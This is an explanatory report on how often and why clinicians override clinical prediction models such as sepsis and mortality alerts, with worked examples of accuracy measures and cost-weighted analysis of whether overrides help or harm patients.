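# Human override of clinical prediction models and the trade-off with explainability

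## What is a clinical prediction model, and what counts as overriding it?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that estimates the probability of a patient outcome from recorded data. The outcome might be death, a cardiac arrest, a move to intensive care, or sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Most of the data are already in the hospital's records, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results, and diagnoses. Hospitals use the estimates to decide which patients to see sooner, and clinicians are usually free to disregard them. An override is a clinician's decision to reject or change a model's prediction or the action it recommends.

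The idea is older than machine learning. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (Hadweh, Niset and colleagues, 2025) traces it to programs of the 1970s such as MYCIN, which used hand-written if–then rules to choose antibiotics. Later statistical scores such as APACHE and SAPS convert a weighted sum of measurements into a risk of death. Most current models are built by supervised learning. Developers give an algorithm the records and outcomes of past patients, and the algorithm adjusts its internal weights until its outputs fit those outcomes. Any omissions or distortions in the records therefore carry over into the model.

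Predicting an outcome differs from reading a scan. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Better Than Human Clinicians in Predicting Patient Outcomes?*, Lee (2020) points out that a tumour is already either present in the image or not, whereas a death within 30 days has not happened yet. Lee adds that clinicians see and hear things at the bedside that never reach the record, and that they rarely write down their own forecasts. Without a written forecast, researchers studying overrides cannot tell whether a doctor who ignored the model had a more accurate forecast in mind.

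### One patient, from record to reply

A 79-year-old woman with heart failure and pneumonia came into hospital yesterday. She is invented, but what happens to her follows a real programme at a 425-bed community hospital in St Louis, which Chi, Kim and colleagues (2023) evaluated in *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality*. On her second day, a machine-learning model runs on her record and returns a score of 0.45, a 45% risk that she will die or leave for hospice care within 30 days. Her score is above the alert threshold of 0.25, so the system notifies a clinician.

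A member of the study team then checks her chart. The process would stop there if she were in intensive care, were about to go home, or had already had a documented talk about her goals of care. None of these applies, so that morning her hospitalist (a doctor who looks after patients on the general wards) gets a secure chat message with the elevated score and some multiple-choice replies, which are meant to encourage a conversation with her about what she wants from treatment if she gets worse. The doctor can choose whether to have that conversation.

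Chi and colleagues chose 0.25 because patients above that score had died or entered hospice about 6.8 times as often as patients below it. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that a threshold should instead be based on the harms of the two possible mistakes. Whoever acts at a threshold t accepts up to (1 − t)/t false alarms for each true one. At 0.25, that means up to three conversations with patients who will live for each one with a patient who won't, which seems acceptable for a conversation. Clinicians disagree more about surgery. When Van Calster and colleagues' example model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, clinicians from different countries set the threshold for advanced surgery anywhere from 5% to 40%, so two doctors who accept the same estimate of 30% can still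 disagree about whether to operate.

### Scoring the model

Here are ten invented patients from one ward. The woman with pneumonia is patient C.

| Patient | Predicted 30-day risk of death | Alert at 0.25? | Died within 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.30 | Yes | No |
| E | 0.28 | Yes | No |
| F | 0.20 | No | Yes |
| G | 0.15 | No | No |
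| H | 0.10 | No | No |
| I | 0.07 | No | No |
| J | 0.05 | No | No |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. The model flagged two of the three patients who died, so its sensitivity is 67%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. It did not flag four of the seven survivors, so its specificity is 57%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome. Two of the five flagged patients died, so this value is 40%. All three measures depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, only patients A and B trigger alerts, so specificity rises to 86% and positive predictive value to 50%, but sensitivity falls to 33%.

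AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. It doesn't require a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the model ranks every pair correctly. For example, three deaths and seven survivors make 21 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. If the patient who died had the higher score in 17 of those pairs, the AUROC is 17/21, or about 0.81.

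Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% die. Ten patients are too few to check this properly, but the model passes the crudest check, because the predicted risks add up to 3.0 and three patients died. Halving every prediction would keep the patients in the same order, so the AUROC would still be 0.81. But the predicted risks would then add up to only half the number of deaths, and patient C's would fall to 0.225, too low to trigger an alert. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point by dividing predictions by 100. A developer who reports only a high AUROC therefore hasn't shown the ward whether a predicted risk of 45% is accurate.

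Positive predictive value also transfers poorly between hospitals. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who had the outcome and specificity only from those who didn't, so changing only the ratio between the two groups affects neither measure, as *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains. Positive predictive value is calculated from both groups, so it changes with the ratio. *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* describes an Indiana pilot of a model whose developers had reported an AUROC of 0.90 and a positive predictive value of 68% for 30-day death. Of the 84 patients above the model's threshold in the pilot, 21 died in hospital or within 30 days of leaving it, so the positive predictive value for hospitalists on that ward was 25%. The pilot excluded patients who died within a day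 or went straight to intensive care, so fewer deaths would be expected.

### Four responses that need four measures

Suppose patient C's doctor thinks 45% is far too high because the patient is off oxygen and walking to the bathroom. The doctor is rejecting the prediction, and we can judge such rejections by checking, over many patients, whether the doctor or the model came closer to what happened. *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026) studied a deep-learning mortality alert that let hospitalists record whether they agreed with it. The hospitalists disagreed with 15.7% of the 1,830 alerts they answered. These responses are enough to calculate the sensitivity and specificity of the doctors' judgment, but not its calibration, because they don't include a probability. The responses also miss cases where the doctor thinks the risk is higher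 than the model predicts. Patient F, at 0.20, triggered no alert, so a doctor who was worried about F had no way to record that.

The doctor might instead accept the 45% and decline the conversation. In the Indiana pilot, hospitalists agreed that all 42 patients in the alerted group were at risk of dying, though they rated 17 as only mildly at risk. They planned a goals-of-care talk or a palliative-care consultation for nine of the 42. Declining may be sensible if the patient is confused today and her daughter arrives tomorrow, or it may just mean that the doctor had no time. Researchers cannot tell which from whether she dies within 30 days. They need to know how often accepted predictions led to the action, and they need some evidence on whether the care matched what the patient wanted. Charts alone do not provide enough information. Chi and colleagues found a documented conversation for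 100 of 168 alerted patients, but the lack of a note for the other 68 does not reveal whether the doctor doubted the score or the value of the talk.

Modifying the action is harder to count. The evidence comes from a simulated exercise on treatment advice, not outcome prediction. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) showed 24 intensive-care clinicians recommendations for sepsis patients from a program that proposes doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Twelve of them adopted only part of a recommendation or adjusted it. They gave the fluid without the drug, changed a dose, or agreed with the drug but delayed it for a couple of hours to see whether fluid worked. A yes-or-no log would record most of these responses as disagreement. A better measure records each component separately and compares it with what clinicians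 do when they haven't seen the advice, because much of the agreement is coincidence. Participants matched the program's full recommendation in about 42% of decisions when they saw it and in 33% when they didn't.

A doctor who never opens the message has made no decision about patient C's risk, so strictly this is not an override, although a careless count will include it. Non-response is measured by the share of all alerts that clinicians respond to within a set time. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes a sepsis system called TREWS, which asks clinicians to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it. Clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts, but only 53% within an hour, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The choice of denominator hardly matters for TREWS, because 62% of evaluated alerts went unconfirmed, against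 66% of all alerts. It matters far more for a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large vendor of electronic records. In 2023, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of that model's alerts, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Most of the other 87% were unread messages, so counting them as overrides would be wrong.

Even when clinicians explicitly dismiss an alert, they may not disagree with the model. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* said they dismissed alerts because they were already evaluating the patient for sepsis, or because the patient belonged to another team. Both look like rejections in the log, but in the first case the clinician and the model agree.

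### Seeing the reasons and keeping the decision

Some models, called inherently interpretable, are simple enough that a clinician can read and check the full calculation. One example is the Queensland Adult Deterioration Detection System, which converts vital signs such as breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature into a score from 0 to 8 or more. A nurse who doubts the total can look up which sign raised it. But clinicians can check a score and still not find it meaningful. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024) studied the system at two Brisbane hospitals, and doctors said the scores felt arbitrary compared with the probability of a specific event.

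TREWS is an opaque model that combines many measurements in ways no one could follow on a ward round. Its developers therefore added a post hoc explanation, in which a second method accounts for the model's output after the fact. For each measurement, the software replaces the patient's value with the population average and recalculates the risk. It then puts a star on the screen next to the values whose replacement changes the risk most. A clinician can see from a star that the lactate result, for example, mattered a lot to this alert, but not how the model combined it with the other measurements. Other explanation methods work differently, and whether any of them helps doctors decide when to override is a separate empirical question.

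Explainability is the degree to which a person can be told, in terms they understand, why a model gave a particular output. These systems also differ in human control, the degree to which a clinician has the authority, information and time to change or stop what the model recommends. *CPT Appendix S*, which the American Medical Association (AMA) revised in May 2026, classifies software for billing codes. At one of its levels, the software only gives advice, and a physician must implement or reject the recommendation. The message about patient C fits this level. At higher levels, the software acts unless someone objects. The physician may get a chance to cancel before anything happens, or the action may start by itself and continue until a physician intervenes. For patient C, this could mean a palliative-care consultation that goes ahead tomorrow unless her doctor cancels it. An arrangement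 beyond the AMA's scale has no human review of individual cases. People set the threshold and audit the totals, but nobody reviews patient C before the software acts on her score.

Working systems mix these. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes 11 hospitals where software recalculates a deterioration score every 15 minutes and automatically summons the rapid response team, which decides on treatment. A right to refuse does not guarantee much by itself, since people tend to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias.

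Clinicians can also have less control over how they respond to a model that is more explainable. The Queensland score is easy to read, but hospital rules require the nurse to assess the patient and, at higher scores, to notify a doctor, whatever the nurse thinks of the score. TREWS is opaque apart from its stars, but a clinician can dismiss it with a click. Lee holds that clinicians cannot completely trust an algorithm until they understand why it reached its conclusion. The 20 TREWS users whom Henry and colleagues interviewed, all at one hospital, mostly did not expect that understanding the logic of a single alert would change their decisions, and they saw the final responsibility as theirs whether or not they understood it.

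The dispute is about whether it matters more that clinicians can see why a model gave its output or that they can overrule it.

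## How often do clinicians override predictions, and for what reasons?

Clinicians often override software, but researchers count overrides in different ways, so there is no single rate. The longest record comes from medication alerts, which are based on fixed rules rather than predictions. When a doctor orders a drug, the software warns if the dose is above a limit or the patient has a recorded allergy.

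*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) covers 18 months of medication alerts in the emergency department of a large teaching hospital in Seoul. Doctors entered 748,339 medication orders and received 102,887 alerts. They overrode 65,616 of the alerts (63.8%), which is about nine overrides for every 100 orders.

The researchers used rules to identify overrides, without requiring those doctors to declare them. The rules labelled an alert as overridden if the doctor completed the order without changing what the alert had flagged. The labels agreed with a chart review 95% of the time. But the alerts appeared as a line of text inside the order screen and didn't interrupt anyone, so a doctor who never noticed one also counted as overriding it.

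In Seoul, residents overrode 64% of their alerts and faculty 56%, although people often assume that senior doctors override more because they already know the information in the alert. Doctors also overrode a smaller share of alerts for the sickest patients (57%) than for the least sick (69%).

Many alerts deserve to be overridden, so a high override rate is not necessarily a bad sign. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In the studies that assessed whether overrides were appropriate, reviewers (usually pharmacists or physicians) checked the doctor's reason against the chart and published guidelines. They judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Even for drug interaction alerts in intensive care, reviewers in one study judged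 none of the overrides appropriate, while those in another judged 84% appropriate. Doctors are unlikely to differ that much, and the reviewers' criteria and each hospital's choice of alerts probably explain a lot of the gap. Still, all five studies that looked for harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

A dose alert means that a dose is above a set limit, whereas a sepsis alert is a prediction about what is happening to a patient or will happen soon, so the clinician has to decide how much to rely on it.

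Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. A later review, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026), reports that at the alert threshold the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

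Out of every 1,000 hospitalizations, about 70 involve sepsis, and Epic's model flags 23 of them. It also flags about 158 of the 930 without sepsis. A clinician who checks each of the 181 flagged patients once would find one case of sepsis for roughly every eight patients. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the same figure. Clinicians who rechecked patients at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would need to evaluate 109 patients to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

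Epic replied that each health system has to choose its own threshold to balance missed cases against false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is true of any model, but this one already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and would miss even more at a higher threshold.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new model's positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%, so even at the best site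 about three in four flagged patients did not develop sepsis. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The new version is better, but more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original in August 2025.

### Where the 13% figure comes from

These validations did not measure how staff responded to the model. The best-known figure on that response is that staff at one health system acknowledged 13% of alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits this figure to *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024), but it does not appear in that paper's main text. The paper compares how well six scores identify patients who will die on a ward or move to intensive care, and the Epic Sepsis Model is not among them.

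The earliest source found for the figure is AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024). In the webinar, Jennifer Johnson, a critical care nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven Health, said that the sepsis model had fired more than 140,000 times in the first ten months of 2023 and that staff had acknowledged 13% of the alerts. Johnson also co-wrote the paper by Edelson and colleagues, which used data from the same health system, and this may explain the citation error.

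The denominator is the number of alerts fired at one health system, so one patient could account for many of them. The figure does not separate alerts that nobody opened from alerts that somebody read without clicking.

AgileMD also has a commercial interest, because it sells eCART, the deterioration score that Yale adopted. The recap contrasts the 13% response rate with nurses completing a sepsis screen or recording their level of worry for over 90% of patients with raised eCART scores. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 13% is a share of alerts rather than patients. Yale had also built new workflows around eCART and tracked whether staff followed them. The 13% is good evidence that staff left most of these alerts unanswered, but the contrast doesn't show that a better model alone would have fixed that.

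### An accurate tool that doctors stopped opening

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system in the emergency department* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial of SHAKED, a tool that uses several language models to make suggestions. Emergency doctors gradually stopped using it, according to Yesil's October 2026 article, *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. SHAKED does not predict outcomes, so the trial is evidence about how doctors use software on a busy shift, not about how they judge a risk score.

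The trial ran for four weeks in two parallel units of one emergency department and included 1,138 patients. Doctors in one unit had the tool, while those in the other worked as usual. Use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% during the trial. Each additional hour on shift also cut the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). If that rate held steady, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening the tool at one point in a shift would have about a 21% chance four hours later.

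Poor advice doesn't seem to explain the fall in use, since expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate. But the tool also had little visible benefit, as patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Yesil attributes the fall to fatigue, which is plausible, but the trial measured hours on shift, and a doctor's work can change over a shift in other ways. The fall over four weeks could also reflect novelty wearing off. The odds of doctors using the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they kept opening it where they thought it was worth the time.

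### Why alerts go unanswered

False alarms are the most obvious reason clinicians override predictions. A nurse who has checked seven flagged patients and found no sepsis has reason to doubt the next alert, and she has other patients to care for. Over time she may stop responding to alerts at all, which is known as alert fatigue. Skipping any one alert can be reasonable, but habitually ignoring them is dangerous. At a positive predictive value of 12%, about 12 of every 100 flagged patients have sepsis, and staff who ignore the alerts have to identify those patients another way.

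Workload makes this worse, because even a correct alert takes time. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which providers paid less attention to each alert when they received more of them per patient encounter. Early in the pandemic, sepsis alerts increased by 43% across 24 hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue*. The trade outlet EHRIntelligence reported that the University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many.

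Clinicians also ignore alerts that repeat what they already know. Sepsis models are especially prone to producing these alerts because a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture or starts antibiotics, and those orders raise the model's risk score. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a test of the Epic model on 77,000 hospitalized adults. The model looked accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy score fell from 87% to 53%, barely better than guessing, when researchers kept only predictions made before a blood culture order.

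In the 2021 validation, the model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, 60% of whom received timely antibiotics anyway. The model flagged a patient whom clinicians had missed in only 7% of sepsis cases. This may help explain why the hospital clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative, and why many of the trainees in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* found them disruptive and unhelpful.

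The second version of the Epic model does better here. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. For the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order. But the alerts were live during the study, so they may have prompted some of the orders. Staff who learned to ignore the old alerts would also have to notice that the new ones are more useful before they started acting on them.

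### What clinicians do with advice they have read

Alert logs cannot show what a clinician was thinking. The simulated sepsis exercise by Sivaraman and colleagues can, at least in part, because its 24 clinicians talked aloud while they worked. Each of them made three decisions with the program's treatment advice on screen, and the researchers found four patterns of response:

- **Ignore (7 clinicians).** The advice never changed their decision.
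- **Negotiate (12).** They took some parts of the advice and rejected or delayed others.
- **Consider (3).** They either followed the advice completely or set it aside, and they followed it when they felt unsure.
- **Rely (2).** They accepted at least part of the advice every time.

The advice had no effect on 45 of the 72 decisions. That share would probably be lower in ordinary practice, because the researchers chose cases in which the program disagreed with what doctors had most often done. Clinicians who "ignored" the advice had sometimes considered it. One said it had made them think harder about starting a vasopressor, and then gave fluids as planned. But in three of the 21 decisions by the "ignore" group, the clinician never mentioned the advice.

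Many of the reasons concerned the individual patient. Eleven clinicians said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to check whether more fluid would help. The program had no access to such tests or to how ill the patient looked. Some clinicians argued more broadly that patients vary too much for population averages to guide individual care. This argument is weaker because it applies to every patient, so it doesn't help a doctor decide which advice to reject. A leg raise can help because it gives the doctor information about the particular patient that the program lacks.

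Other clinicians did not trust the program. Eight expected it to follow the sepsis guidelines, which put fluids before vasopressors, and some treated any departure as a mistake. One said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI." The doses also looked strange because the program sorted past doses into bins. One bin came out at 75 mL of fluid over four hours, which a participant compared to sprinkling water on the patient. Five clinicians judged the advice by how closely it matched their own practice. Clinicians who do this will reject advice that would change what they do. Several others wanted rigorous evidence that the program improved outcomes before they would trust it, which seems fair, since nobody had tested it prospectively on patients.

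### Why a low response rate is not disagreement

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts overrides into five types by cause. In a context override, the clinician knows something that the record lacks, for example that the patient has stopped taking a drug. In a judgment override, the clinician has the same information as the system but reaches a different conclusion. A workflow override happens when the clinician agrees but has no time that day, and a protocol override happens when a hospital rule takes priority. In a capability override, the clinician doesn't feel able to carry out the recommendation. The paper's example is a nurse practitioner who has never started a certain heart failure drug and refers the patient to a cardiologist instead.

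Only a judgment override is clearly a disagreement with the system's reasoning. If developers treat all five types of override as rejections, they may train a system to stop making correct but difficult recommendations. The framework comes from a company's work on chronic disease, and Singh and colleagues have not yet reported tests of it. It is also hard to apply because clinicians don't label their overrides by type, so someone has to infer the type from patterns in the data.

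Asking users for a reason helps a little in explaining why they override alerts. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which again is not an outcome prediction. Users overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%). In 650 of the overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. If these reasons were accurate, 88% of the overrides were postponements, but some users may have clicked whichever reason closed the window fastest.

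The 13% figure from Yale comes without reasons, so it is an even poorer guide to how often clinicians disagree with predictions. Asking clinicians directly gives a better estimate. When hospitalists were asked about a mortality alert, they disagreed with it in 15.7% of their answers.

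## When does an override make a prediction more accurate or safer?

A hospitalist who rejects a mortality alert is claiming to predict that patient's outcome better than the model did. Psychologists tested such claims long before hospitals had prediction software, and found that experts rarely predicted more accurately than statistical models.

### Meehl and the broken leg

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing predictions about people made by expert judgment with those made by a formula that always gives the same answer for the same facts. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods, on questions such as who would do well in college or break parole. In every study the formula did at least as well as the experts, even though many of the formulas could have been better.

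William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies in their meta-analysis *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview with the person, which weakens the argument that overrides are justified by what doctors learn from talking to patients.

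Most of these studies compared an expert working alone with a formula working alone. A doctor who overrides an alert has seen the formula's answer and departs from it only sometimes, which could in principle be more accurate than either alone. In Meehl's classic example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare in the data. The same is true of a nurse who knows that an alarming lactate result came from a mislabelled tube. In both cases, the person knows a fact that is close to certain, strongly affects the prediction, and is missing from the record.

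Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. This happens partly because true exceptions are rare. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 are true exceptions, and a very good clinician recognises nine of them but also sees an exception in 5% of the other 990 patients, or about 50 people. Only nine of the clinician's roughly 59 overrides (15%) then rest on a real exception. Clinicians also seldom find out how their overrides turned out, so they have little chance to learn to make fewer.

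Criminal justice has a longer record of formal overrides than medicine. In Canada, prison and probation staff score an offender's risk of reoffending with a checklist and may then move the offender to a different risk category. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) reviews the research on these overrides. In one study of 38,689 offenders, the checklist had an AUROC of 0.740 and the override 0.456, slightly worse than guessing. Several other studies reached similar conclusions, although a small one with 19 overrides found that they improved prediction.

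Some studies also found that staff were more likely to override scores close to the boundary between two risk categories. True exceptions should occur at any score, so this pattern suggests that staff often disagreed about where the boundary should be. In another sample, staff overrode the risk category of about half of the convicted sex offenders, and 98.8% of those overrides raised it. These overrides seem to reflect caution about sex offences more than knowledge about individual offenders.

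### How many overrides have to be right?

Take a model that gives only a yes or a no, for example on whether a patient will die within 30 days. Clinicians override it in a share r of all cases, and a share q of their overrides are right. Because there are only two possible answers, the clinician is right exactly when the model was wrong. Without the overrides, the model would have been right in a share 1 − q of those cases. The overrides therefore change accuracy across all cases by

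r × [q − (1 − q)] = r(2q − 1)

Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct. If clinicians override the model in 5% of cases, accuracy rises by one percentage point when 60% of the overrides are correct and falls by one point when 40% are.

How hard it is for a clinician's overrides to be right more than half the time depends on how accurate the model is. If a model is right in 90% of cases, a clinician who overrides it at random will be right in only 10% of those overrides. To do better than the model, the clinician must identify a group of patients for whom the model is wrong more than half the time, which is over five times its usual error rate. That is hard without information that the model lacks.

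Clinicians may have less of this information than they think, because a model can pick up their suspicions from their orders, as Epic's first sepsis model did. *Behind the paper*, a post by researchers who studied this, describes models built only from billing records, covering nearly 43 million hospitalizations, of what doctors ordered and used. These models had an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, close to that of models built from full medical records. They used about 120 pieces of information per patient, compared with 217,000 for the full-record models. The post gives the example of an order for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, which a model can treat as a sign of a heart attack.

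A doctor who agrees with such a model hasn't really received a second opinion. But a doctor who ordered troponin only as a routine precaution knows the order is weaker evidence than usual, and so has good reason to discount the prediction.

### When a missed case costs more than a false alarm

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, though clinicians rarely see them as equal. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 30 of the 100 would die if nobody acted on the alert. Clinicians dismiss 40 of the alerts, correctly for 34 patients and wrongly for six, who would die. The override rate r is 40/1,000, or 0.04, and the share of overrides that are correct, q, is 34/40, or 0.85, so accuracy rises by 0.04 × 0.70, or 2.8 percentage points.

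Now suppose a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. The dismissals prevent 34 units of harm by avoiding false alarms but cause 54 units through the six misses, for a net harm of 20 units. The table compares the dismissals with two careless policies.

| Policy | False alarms avoided | Deaths missed | Change in accuracy | Net result when a miss costs 9 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians dismiss 40 alerts | 34 | 6 | +2.8 points | 20 units lost |
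| Staff dismiss 40 alerts at random | 28 | 12 | +1.6 points | 80 units lost |
| Staff dismiss all 100 alerts | 70 | 30 | +4.0 points | 200 units lost |

When fewer than half of a model's alerts are true, dismissing alerts at random makes the predictions more accurate on average, and dismissing all of them gives the largest average gain. Most alerts for sepsis or death are false, so a study that reports only that overrides improved accuracy shows very little.

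A better rule includes the costs. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of a missed case, and p the risk among the patients whose alerts clinicians dismiss. Keeping those alerts costs (1 − p) × C_FP per patient on average, because a share 1 − p are false. Dismissing them costs p × C_FN. Dismissal is therefore cheaper only when

p < C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed case as 9, dismissing patients reduces total harm only when fewer than 10% of them are true cases. Of the 40 patients the clinicians dismissed, six (15%) were true cases, so the overrides increased total harm. If only four had been true cases, the harm avoided and the harm added would both have been 36 units.

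The clinicians in this example were good at separating high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The patients they kept on the list had a risk of 40% (24/60), compared with 15% for those they dismissed. Their overrides did harm because they dismissed too many alerts given how serious a miss was, and ranking patients more accurately wouldn't necessarily have prevented that harm.

Statisticians use the same rule to decide whom to treat. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive it by weighing the benefit of treating someone who has a disease against the harm of treating someone who doesn't. The earlier trade-off of (1 − t)/t false alarms for each true one is then the ratio of that benefit to that harm. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, for example, a man who would have a prostate biopsy only at a cancer risk of 20% or more in effect considers a missed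 cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Both papers combine the two kinds of mistake in a measure called net benefit. At a threshold t, it is the share of all patients who are true positives, minus t/(1 − t) times the share who are false positives. With t at 10%, the alerts in the example have a net benefit of 0.030 − 0.070/9, or about 0.022. The dismissals lower it to 0.024 − 0.036/9, or 0.020. This loss is equivalent to catching about two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with no reduction in false alarms.

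Clinicians weigh the two mistakes differently, as they did with the ovarian tumours. In the example, the dismissals would do good on balance if a miss did less harm than about 5.7 false alarms (34/6). Two hospitals could therefore look at the same log and reasonably disagree about whether the overrides did harm. The harm from a miss also depends on what acting on the alert could achieve. If no treatment would have saved the six patients, they might have lost a conversation about their wishes, which matters but is not a preventable death.

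### Comparing overrides with a different threshold

So far, this report has compared overriding some alerts with acting on all of them. Often the right comparison is with raising the alert threshold, which also reduces the number of alerts.

The clinicians in the example cut the list from 100 patients to 60. The hospital could have done the same by raising the threshold until the model flagged only its 60 highest-risk patients. The clinicians' list contains 24 patients who would die. If the model's top 60 contained 27, the higher threshold would catch three more deaths from a list of the same length, and nobody would have to spend time dismissing alerts. If the top 60 contained 21, the clinicians' judgment would have caught three more deaths than the higher threshold. The override log alone isn't enough to tell which is true, but anyone who has the original risk scores can rerun the model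 at the higher threshold. Saleska and colleagues' study made this kind of comparison between hospitalists' agreement with a mortality alert and a higher threshold.

This method separates two reasons for overriding. A clinician may think the model has ranked patients wrongly, or may accept the ranking but want alerts only for higher-risk patients. In the second case, the hospital should reconsider the alert threshold, because having each clinician correct for it one alert at a time is slow and inconsistent.

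Thresholds sometimes need correcting. Developers often choose the one that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, which ignores how much harm missed cases and false alarms each do. Rousson and Zumbrunn tried this method with a model of death from coronary heart disease within 30 years, using records of 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study. It set the threshold at about 31%. For a clinician who would have chosen a much higher or lower threshold, following the model was worse than treating everyone or treating no one. A clinician who often overrides a model whose threshold was set this way may be making up for a poor choice of threshold.

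The most careful use of the method comes from bail decisions, not medicine. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States who received a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who overrides only to release more people would match the algorithm's results at that rate, so any difference in how often released defendants miss court or are rearrested must come from how well she picks whom to release.

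On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The judges who beat the algorithm and those who didn't overrode it at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court couldn't have identified the judges who beat the algorithm by counting overrides.

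The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. This evidence on motives is only suggestive, but it fits the broken-leg account, in which outside information helps people who can tell which facts matter and misleads everyone else.

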